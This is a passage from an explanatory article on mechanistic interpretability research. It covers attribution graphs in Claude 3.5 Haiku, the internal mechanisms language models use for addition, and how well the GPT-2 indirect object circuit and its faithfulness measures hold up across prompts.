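Each term depends on how active the two features are and on the head's weights. In a prompt about an aunt called Mary Sue that stopped after the second "Aunt Mary", two pairs of features had the largest terms. One pair matched "Mary" with "token after Mary", and the other matched two features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Pairs that mixed features from these two matches contributed little, so the heads were using two separate clues.

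For Aunt Sally, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle signal from the word "Sally", in the keys of 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, Haiku predicted common aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads tended to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the prompt called for a choice between options. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on "1945" and adding them to the wrong answers.

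In a third example, the researchers were surprised by how Haiku answered a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted and led to a "Yes", while others attended to it when the colour didn't fit and led to a "No". Haiku apparently relied on these heads instead of first working out the colour of a banana and then comparing it with the one in the question. Changing the colour features that the heads received from yellow to red was enough to turn the "Yes" into a "No".

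The new method has drawbacks. To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the arrows through the MLPs are no longer simple sums and may generalise even less well to other prompts. They can explain why a head gave one position a high score, but attention also depends on the other positions' scores, and someone still has to look through those positions to see why they scored lower. In the World War II example, they also couldn't determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

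Other researchers have tried replacing the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced a substitute made of many small, rarely active attention units, and used it to recover an induction circuit in a two-layer model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and presented a Dallas graph that included such units. The tool also lists the pairs of features that led each unit to attend where it did.

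A different approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to far fewer positions. Over ten graphs, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of the influence carried by attention. This helps people who can choose which model to use, but the retrained model's simpler circuits might not be the ones in the original.

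### Existence proofs

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. One good case is enough to refute a universal claim. The Dallas experiment is a counterexample to the claim that Haiku only ever looks up memorised answers, much as a single patient can refute a theory in neuropsychology. But one case can't show how often Haiku reasons in two steps.

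The other published cases can't show how often the model uses intermediate steps either, because the researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Haiku. Suppose they had tried 100 prompts and found intermediate steps in all 25 of the ones they could understand. The true share could then be anything from 25 to 100 percent, because nobody knows what happened in the other 75.

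The 25 wouldn't be a random selection either. Lindsey and colleagues call their published examples "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". A prompt is more likely to yield a readable graph if the transcoder has features for the relevant concepts, the crucial step doesn't depend on where the model attends, and the mechanism works through active features. By default, the graph leaves out features that mattered because they were inactive. Mechanisms that meet these conditions will therefore look more common than they are.

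In their study of poetry, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were sometimes active before Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet. Intervening on these features changed the line, which is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may have improvised in the rest, or it may have planned words for which the transcoder had no feature.

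Researchers have also traced cases in other models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that can trace models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing with researchers from several laboratories, report that people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by August 2025. The groups reproduced many of the original findings, although the behaviours in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

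The joint account describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", or records of what a program did on one occasion. The Dallas graph traces how the model got to Austin, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts about cities and states. A broader claim about Haiku would require repeating the experiment with many cities and several phrasings, counting the failures, and checking whether swapping the state changes the answer each time.

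## Adding two numbers: from single traces to a general method

To find out whether Haiku usually works out the state before the capital, researchers would have to choose some cities and phrasings and hope that they are typical. But there are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run a model on all of them, and the right answers are known. If researchers can get from a diagram of one prompt to a general account of how a model does a task, they should be able to do it for addition.

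### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95. In the graph, the calculation splits into parallel paths. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On another, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. Together, the rough size and the last digit are enough to identify the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

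The researchers then inhibited the "ends in 6" features. This suppressed the path for the last digit but left the path for rough size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such coincidences. The experiment is better evidence that the two paths are separate than it is for any explanation of how each one works.

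This graph is only an execution trace, a term Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen use in the joint report by several laboratories. They point out that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it computes x + y for any x and y. The graph for 36 + 59 contains a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which presumably plays no part in 12 + 71. Other features must be involved in that sum, and the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show which ones or whether they work the same way. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen suggest merging graphs from many prompts but leave this to future work.

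### Trying every sum

Ameisen and colleagues studied the general case differently, using a kind of plot that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had applied to neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The plot is a square grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each of the 10,000 cells shows how active a feature is at the equals sign for that sum.

The pattern shows what the feature responds to. A feature for one particular number makes a horizontal or vertical stripe. A feature for one sum makes a diagonal line, because raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" makes a lattice of evenly spaced dots.

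Without the grid, the researchers had mislabelled this kind of feature. They had looked at passages where it was active, seen what came next, and labelled it "the sum ends in 5". In a handful of passages, that is hard to tell apart from "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", since a 5 follows in either case. On the grid, 1,000 sums have an answer that ends in 5, but only 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, 100 in each order.

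They also confused rough-size features that had different degrees of precision. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers because those numbers were common in the text. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse the labels must be for features involved in refusing requests, which come in dozens of gradations. Nobody can list every request in a grid or specify the exact right response to each.

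Even for addition, the grid is complete only for prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". Anthropic's researchers also found the 6-and-9 feature active in academic citations, including one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so Haiku could use the feature to predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. The grid would not have shown this use, so researchers still need text examples.

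The grid also helps to explain why Haiku needs features for pairs of endings at all. A transcoder feature's input is a plain sum. If one part, p, depends on the first number and another, q, on the second, then

input for 1 + 4 = p(1) + q(4)

input for 2 + 3 = p(2) + q(3)

The feature's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four terms appear in both totals. If the feature is above its threshold for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be above it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This means no feature can go from the two numbers to "the sum is 5" in one step. But a feature can detect a pair of final digits. For example, it can receive 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 1 if the second ends in 9, with a threshold of 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues call these "lookup table" features, and later features can combine them.

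### Connections that stay the same on every prompt

The arrows in an attribution graph vary with the prompt, partly because the attention patterns do. But when one feature writes to the residual stream and a later feature reads from the same position, the strength of their direct connection depends only on the transcoder's weights:

global weight = (sum of the source's decoder weights for the layers before the target) · (target's encoder weights)

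Ameisen and colleagues compare the full set of these weights to a connectome. The set maps the transcoder's connections, which may differ from Haiku's, and omits every connection that runs through an attention head.

For addition, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections between them made sense. Features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 and 9, from the one for 7 and 8, and so on. This is much closer to a general method than the single graph was. Features that detect a number feed lookup table features, which feed features for the sum at various levels of precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

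On other subjects, the global weights are usually hard to read because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer entries, so their directions have to overlap. In the earlier example of three concepts stored in two neurons, a check for B gave −0.5 when only A was present. A table of global weights would list that −0.5 as a connection between A and B, even if the two never occur together and the connection therefore never affects anything. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, and many led to features with no clear relation to games.

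One remedy is to adjust each weight by how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = global weight × average(source activation × target activation) ÷ average(target activation)

Suppose the target's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the source's activations are 3, 3, 0 and 0, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero whatever the global weight was. If the source's activations are 0, 0, 3 and 3, the average product is 1.5, which is three times the target's average of 0.5, so a global weight of 0.2 becomes 0.6.

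This adjustment removed many of the unrelated concepts from the game feature's list. But it also moved some connections with tiny global weights near the top, so the result depends heavily on which features occur together. It also misses any feature that suppresses another, since the two are never active at the same time. Addition needed no such adjustment, because running every sum had already shown which features could matter.

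### Numbers on a helix

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic in language models into work that finds an algorithm and work that finds a collection of rules of thumb. The leading proposal for an algorithm is Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 sums. The models got between 77 and 98 percent right.

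Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate a model's activations for a number *a* with nine quantities. One is *a* itself, and the other eight are the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and T is the number of steps in a full turn. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 are in the same place. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, and they call their version with four circles a generalized helix.

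To add two numbers on a circle, add their angles:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10, 36° per step | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| T = 100, 3.6° per step | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The small circle is useful, even though the large one seems to make it unnecessary, because it tolerates larger errors. Neighbouring numbers on the large circle are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 11° would turn 95 into 92. On the small circle they are 36° apart, so the same error would not change the last digit. The two circles' roles look a lot like those of Haiku's separate paths for rough size and last digit.

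In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads copy both numbers' helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test the first part, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then pasted in activations for the right one. The real activations raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the nine-quantity helix approximation and 6.13 for a standard compression of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

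The weak point is the middle of the process. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use an identity from school trigonometry,

cos(a + b) = cos(a) × cos(b) − sin(a) × sin(b)

but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. They acknowledge that the clock could be one method among several.

### A bag of heuristics

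Nikankin and colleagues had studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that the models used no algorithm for arithmetic. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for most of a model's arithmetic, and they plotted each neuron's activity on the grid. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of those answers. It contributes to the answer 158 for 226 − 68, but can't produce that answer alone.

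A few such neurons could together single out one answer. Suppose one adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 140 to 165, and another to every answer ending in 8. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. Each neuron works independently of the others, and the order doesn't matter, which is why Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

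They sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if its strongest inputs overlapped by more than 60 percent with the inputs the heuristic should cover. That threshold is loose for a full explanation of a neuron. They had also drawn up the list of types by looking at the plots, and a neuron that belongs to some larger scheme could easily match one of them.

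Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Haiku, but with connections between them, so they prefer the term "Graph of Heuristics". They did not find a helix, but this is weak evidence against one because their tool would tend to hide it.

### How a transcoder breaks up a curve

A transcoder's training penalises active features but does not reward keeping neighbouring numbers on a helix recognisable as neighbours. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen say that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, and give the helix as their example.

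A circle shows why, using a simpler penalty that adds up the activations. With four features that point up, down, left and right, a point halfway between up and right, at a distance of 1 from the centre, needs two features with an activation of about 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. If we add four diagonal features, one feature with an activation of 1 reconstructs the same point equally well, and the penalty falls to 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this behaviour in real training runs, where autoencoders slightly lowered their loss by "tiling" a circle with more features. A researcher who inspects the result sees a list of separate features rather than a circle.

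Large models appear to contain many shapes of this kind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activations along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Autoencoders captured these shapes only in fragments, with some features covering a small stretch and others overlapping. This may explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, since it pushes the activations off the curve. It may also explain why two training runs can give different dictionaries, since there are many ways to cut up the same curve.

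Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes afterwards by searching for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but this search is unreliable when features respond to several unrelated things.

A curve and a list of features can also both describe the same thing well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the character count as a position on a curve, and families of features divide that curve into stretches. The paper compares these features to place cells, the location-sensitive cells in the hippocampus.

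### Do the accounts conflict?

A similar reconciliation seems to work for addition. A neuron that is active on every sum ending in 5 can be described as a heuristic on its own, but it could also mark one position on a circle with ten steps. The two descriptions differ about how the neurons work together. If the clock account is right, neurons with the same period should combine to give the correct angle for any pair of numbers, which there is no reason to expect from a bag of heuristics.

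In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 percent of the layer, that combine in this way. Ablating them lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the corresponding circle.

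Two of the neurons together distinguish odd sums from even ones, which is a very simple heuristic. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only these two, the model shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. So the clock is made up of simple neurons, and in this layer they are more organised than a bag of heuristics.

The study also partly addresses a question that Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. Neurons in Llama multiply two readings of the residual stream, and the trigonometric identity requires such products. On questions about hours, days and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the number of steps to add. On plain sums, however, both readings mixed both numbers in all 28 neurons, so it remains unclear whether the neurons use the identity.

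Questions about months show the risk of inferring a representation's function from its shape. To find the month six months after August, Llama uses the same 28 neurons to compute 8 + 6 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The model does represent the months on a circle with twelve steps, but it doesn't do the addition by moving halfway round that circle. When Feucht and colleagues pasted the relevant activity from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month.

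Other evidence suggests a description in terms of decimal digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578, replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, and got 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps gave exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. Digits fit well with circles of 10 and 100 steps, but the success rates are modest, so other mechanisms may also be involved. The experiments also used only sums without a carry, where the digits are independent.

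Language models may get large sums wrong because of errors in carrying. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues, who attribute errors in sums of about ten digits to noise that pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits, leaving a digit off by one. An account of addition that predicts a model's mistakes is easier to test than one that only explains its right answers.

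None of this establishes that all language models add the same way. Feucht and colleagues say that their mechanism may not exist outside Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has reported the same test on Haiku. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to expect differences. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether circles appeared depended on how the text was split into tokens. If an answer took several tokens, the model had to compute each one as a remainder after division by 1,000, and it developed circles. If the whole answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation the model learned depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

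## One circuit under changed prompts: the indirect object task

Researchers could test Haiku on every sum of two numbers below 100, but they cannot test a model on every sentence in which one person gives something to another. For almost everything a language model does, they have to pick some prompts and hope the model handles the rest the same way.

Researchers have been doing this with one simple task since 2022. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The sentence about Kristi and the mango was another example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this task, probably in more detail than anyone had traced a language model's behaviour before. Their circuit became the standard test case for new methods, so researchers have learned a lot about how well it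 holds up when the prompts change.

### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3 percent of 100,000 such prompts. They measured the preference as a logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's before the model turns scores into probabilities. The average was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

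To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a more selective kind of swap. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. They then repeated the original run, but replaced one head's output along one chosen path with its output from the three-name run, leaving its output along other paths unchanged. If the logit difference falls, the path carries information that the answer depends on.

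They started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the score of the right name. Each of them copies whatever name it attends to, and on these prompts it mostly attends to "Mary". Next, the researchers looked for heads that influence where those three attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8. They then looked for the heads that feed those four. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

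| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal by a different route, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
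| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The main groups amount to a simple procedure: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The signal to avoid "John" has two parts: which name to avoid, and where in the sentence it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two with further swaps and found that position mattered more.

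The last two groups in the table were a surprise. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, so that it is less badly wrong when it makes a mistake. They discovered the backup heads by ablating all three name movers at once, which lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. Rushing and Nanda later studied this self-repair. The account also leaves out almost all of the MLPs' role, although the model couldn't do the task when the researchers ablated every MLP after the first layer.

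### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for their circuit, and it failed part of one.

The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. Replacing the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

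A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. In the small network with units A and B, where either was enough to produce the output, A alone would have been perfectly faithful. The test of completeness is therefore to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model, and check that the two still behave alike:

incompleteness = | logit difference of the circuit without those heads − logit difference of the model without them |

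There are too many sets of heads to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues used a program to search for the set with the largest gap, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. So the circuit doesn't contain everything that GPT-2 small can use for this task.

The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary parts. For each head in the circuit, the researchers looked for a situation where removing it made a difference, usually after removing similar heads first. Every head passed, though some contributed as little as 1 percent of the original logit difference.

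A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well on faithfulness as the full one, but much worse on completeness when tested with random sets and whole groups of heads. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the larger circuit, yet it is the test researchers still use. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, note that researchers seldom run the full completeness test because it is complicated and resource-intensive.

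Later researchers also automated the search. The usual programs estimate the effect of every connection in the model with a formula like the one Han and colleagues used for neurons. They average the estimates over many prompts, then add connections to the circuit, strongest first, until it is faithful enough, typically 80 percent. This takes far less work than path patching by hand, but the result depends heavily on the faithfulness score and the choice of prompts.

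### What the 87 percent depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the faithfulness of the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. Scores were lower when they replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many. Scores were also lower when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence, including positions where the circuit is no longer supposed to use them. Wang and colleagues had removed whole heads; cutting individual connections instead gave much higher scores. The version that best matches the discoverers' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent. This means the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did, presumably because the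 ablation had removed parts of the model that work against that name.

The circuit's percentage score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit on one prompt, and 0.5 for the model and 1 for the circuit on another. Averaging across prompts first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a score of about 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too.

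Some of this disagreement disappears once the researchers say what they want the circuit to explain. Replacing the outside activity with its average over three-name prompts preserves the information that *some* name should come next, because that is true of all the prompts. The circuit then only has to explain how the model chooses between names. Setting the outside activity to zero destroys that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Neither method is wrong, but a circuit that passes the first test may fail the second.

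Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny models whose weights come from a compiler instead of training, so the right circuit is known in advance, as it was for the computer chip. Three search programs had seemed to fail on these models. The reference answer listed the connections that matter when activity is set to zero, but the programs look for connections that matter when it is replaced with activity from another prompt. When Miller and colleagues corrected the reference answer and had all three programs test connections instead of whole components, every program recovered the circuit perfectly. This result is more encouraging than any from the chip experiment, though the models are far simpler than GPT-2.

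Even with clearer definitions and a fixed method, scores varied between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme scores probably come from prompts where the model rates the two names almost equally likely, since the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. But the circuit was also consistently more faithful when the answer was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first, a difference that an average of 87 percent doesn't show.

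### New sentences, same task

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that should confuse the model. They added a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. As they predicted, GPT-2 small made more mistakes, preferring the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4 percent, so the extra length did not cause the mistakes.

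However, the model still preferred the right name on more than three-quarters of these prompts. A procedure that crosses out every repeated name would cross out both, leaving none to choose. Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on altered prompts in 2024. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that they found the model reused the circuit with additional input connections. So the heads that Wang and colleagues identified seem to do more than the three-step description covers.

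Another way to study the effect of the prompt is to trace a circuit for each prompt and compare the circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this without a transcoder. When a head attends from one position to another, its score is a sum of contributions, each from an earlier part of the model writing in one direction. Their program removes the largest contributions one by one until the head no longer attends there, and counts the removed ones as the signals that caused the attention. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals, working back to the start of the model.

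Franco and colleagues traced the indirect object task on many prompts and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or the second name, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups were smaller and more numerous, and they followed the wording. Results from GPT-2 small alone therefore could not have shown which prompt changes leave a circuit largely the same.

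GPT-2 uses the same name mover head for both groups, but different signals determine where the head attends. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and the match makes the name mover attend to "Kelly". This signal can't work when the answer is the first name, and in those prompts the name mover receives more general signals about repeated and parallel structure. A language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The evidence that the signals differ is stronger, because they calculated the difference from the activations without using the labels.

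This may also explain why the original circuit is more faithful with one order of names than with the other. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, so they could have merged two partly different mechanisms into one diagram.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed how easily such a merger can go unnoticed. They mixed two largely unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists the objects in several boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 for faithfulness on entity binding, where 1 would match the model and 0 is the score with the whole circuit ablated. A circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70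 on entity binding, as good as or better than the separate circuits on their own tasks. Almost all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have had no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote versions of each task that differed in complexity, grammar or subject matter, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive instead of the active. For each pair of versions, they checked whether the circuit from one still explained the model's behaviour on the other, allowing for random variation:

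| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, over three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. A circuit that works in only one direction may be the larger of the two and contain the other, so those 86 pairs aren't all evidence of different mechanisms. The seven pairs in the last column are the strongest evidence, and four of them come from the indirect object task. Repeated sequences passed every time. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups with similar patterns of important connections, then looking for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, since similar patterns don't prove the mechanism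 is the same.

### Parts that recur

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the best evidence that a change of prompt doesn't always need a new circuit. If it did, a collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. Merullo and colleagues first reproduced the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the original model. They then traced the circuit for a task that looks quite different, in which the model reads a list of objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil.

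Of the 32 heads that were important in either task, 25 were important in both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and late heads copy a word from earlier in the prompt. In between, inhibition heads steer the late heads' attention away from certain words in the name task, while other heads steer it towards certain words in the colour task.

GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active on these prompts too, but spread their signal over all the colours, which didn't help the model pick the right one. They adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more as it does for names, and accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. Later heads changed as expected from the original circuit. This is strong evidence that the two tasks share a circuit, because an accidental overlap would give no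 reason to expect the improvement.

The 78 percent overlap is weaker evidence by itself. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, on six tasks and in five models. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, typically 89 percent of the circuit for one prompt consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. But the circuits weren't specific to the task. With the most common search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks.

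Individual neurons gave the reverse result. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons. The one exception was the indirect object task, where ablating the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. But only about 4 percent of the neurons in one prompt's circuit recurred in half of the other prompts' circuits.

Li and Subramani also compared two search methods. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). The circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If two tasks appear to share most of their circuit, the search method may therefore be the reason.

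Li and Subramani apply this criticism to Merullo and colleagues, but it doesn't fit their work very well. In the one model Li and Subramani examined closely, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six tasks were MLPs, but Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also point out that in GPT-2 small, the known circuit for choosing a later year shares almost no heads with the one for indirect objects. Their evidence included the successful repair as well as the overlap.

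Heads can also be stable when only the style of the prompt changes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared instructions with lists of examples as prompts for tasks such as naming a country's capital. On average, the two styles shared 73 percent of the heads found for a task, and these heads produced the same outputs in both. This is compatible with the different signals that Franco and colleagues found, because those were inputs to a head, and a name mover can receive different directions on different prompts and still do the same copying.

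Tigges and colleagues found a similar stability over time. They followed the indirect object task and three others through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models. Individual heads took on a role and were later replaced by others, but the overall procedure stayed the same and was similar in models of very different sizes. However, their 70 prompts for the indirect object task came from the generator that Wang and colleagues had written. The results make it more likely that a circuit will persist through further training, but they can't show that the model will use it on a new kind of sentence.

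Features from transcoders and autoencoders are more like neurons than heads in how consistently they recur across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve of their "during" prompts. They also found that larger transcoders, which capture more of the model's activity, have even narrower features, which makes it harder to find any that recur. Li and Subramani found much the same in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent across prompts than neurons.

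Grouping related features by hand, as in the Dallas graph, makes a diagram look more general than the individual features are. If one "say during" feature is active on the first prompt and a different one on the second, a researcher can put both in the same group and report that the group is active on both prompts. To test whether the mechanism is the same, the researcher would have to decide which features belong to the group using some prompts, then test that same group on others.

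### Prompts as a sample

Psychologists had already run into this problem. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised experiments on language that used, say, twenty nouns and twenty verbs to reach conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. The statistics allowed for differences between the people but not between the words, so a few unusual verbs could produce a statistically significant difference that would vanish with other verbs. Jacob Westfall and colleagues made the same criticism of fMRI studies in 2016. If volunteers in a scanner all look at the same ten faces, adding volunteers gives a more precise measurement of the response to those faces but doesn't help to show how people respond to other faces.

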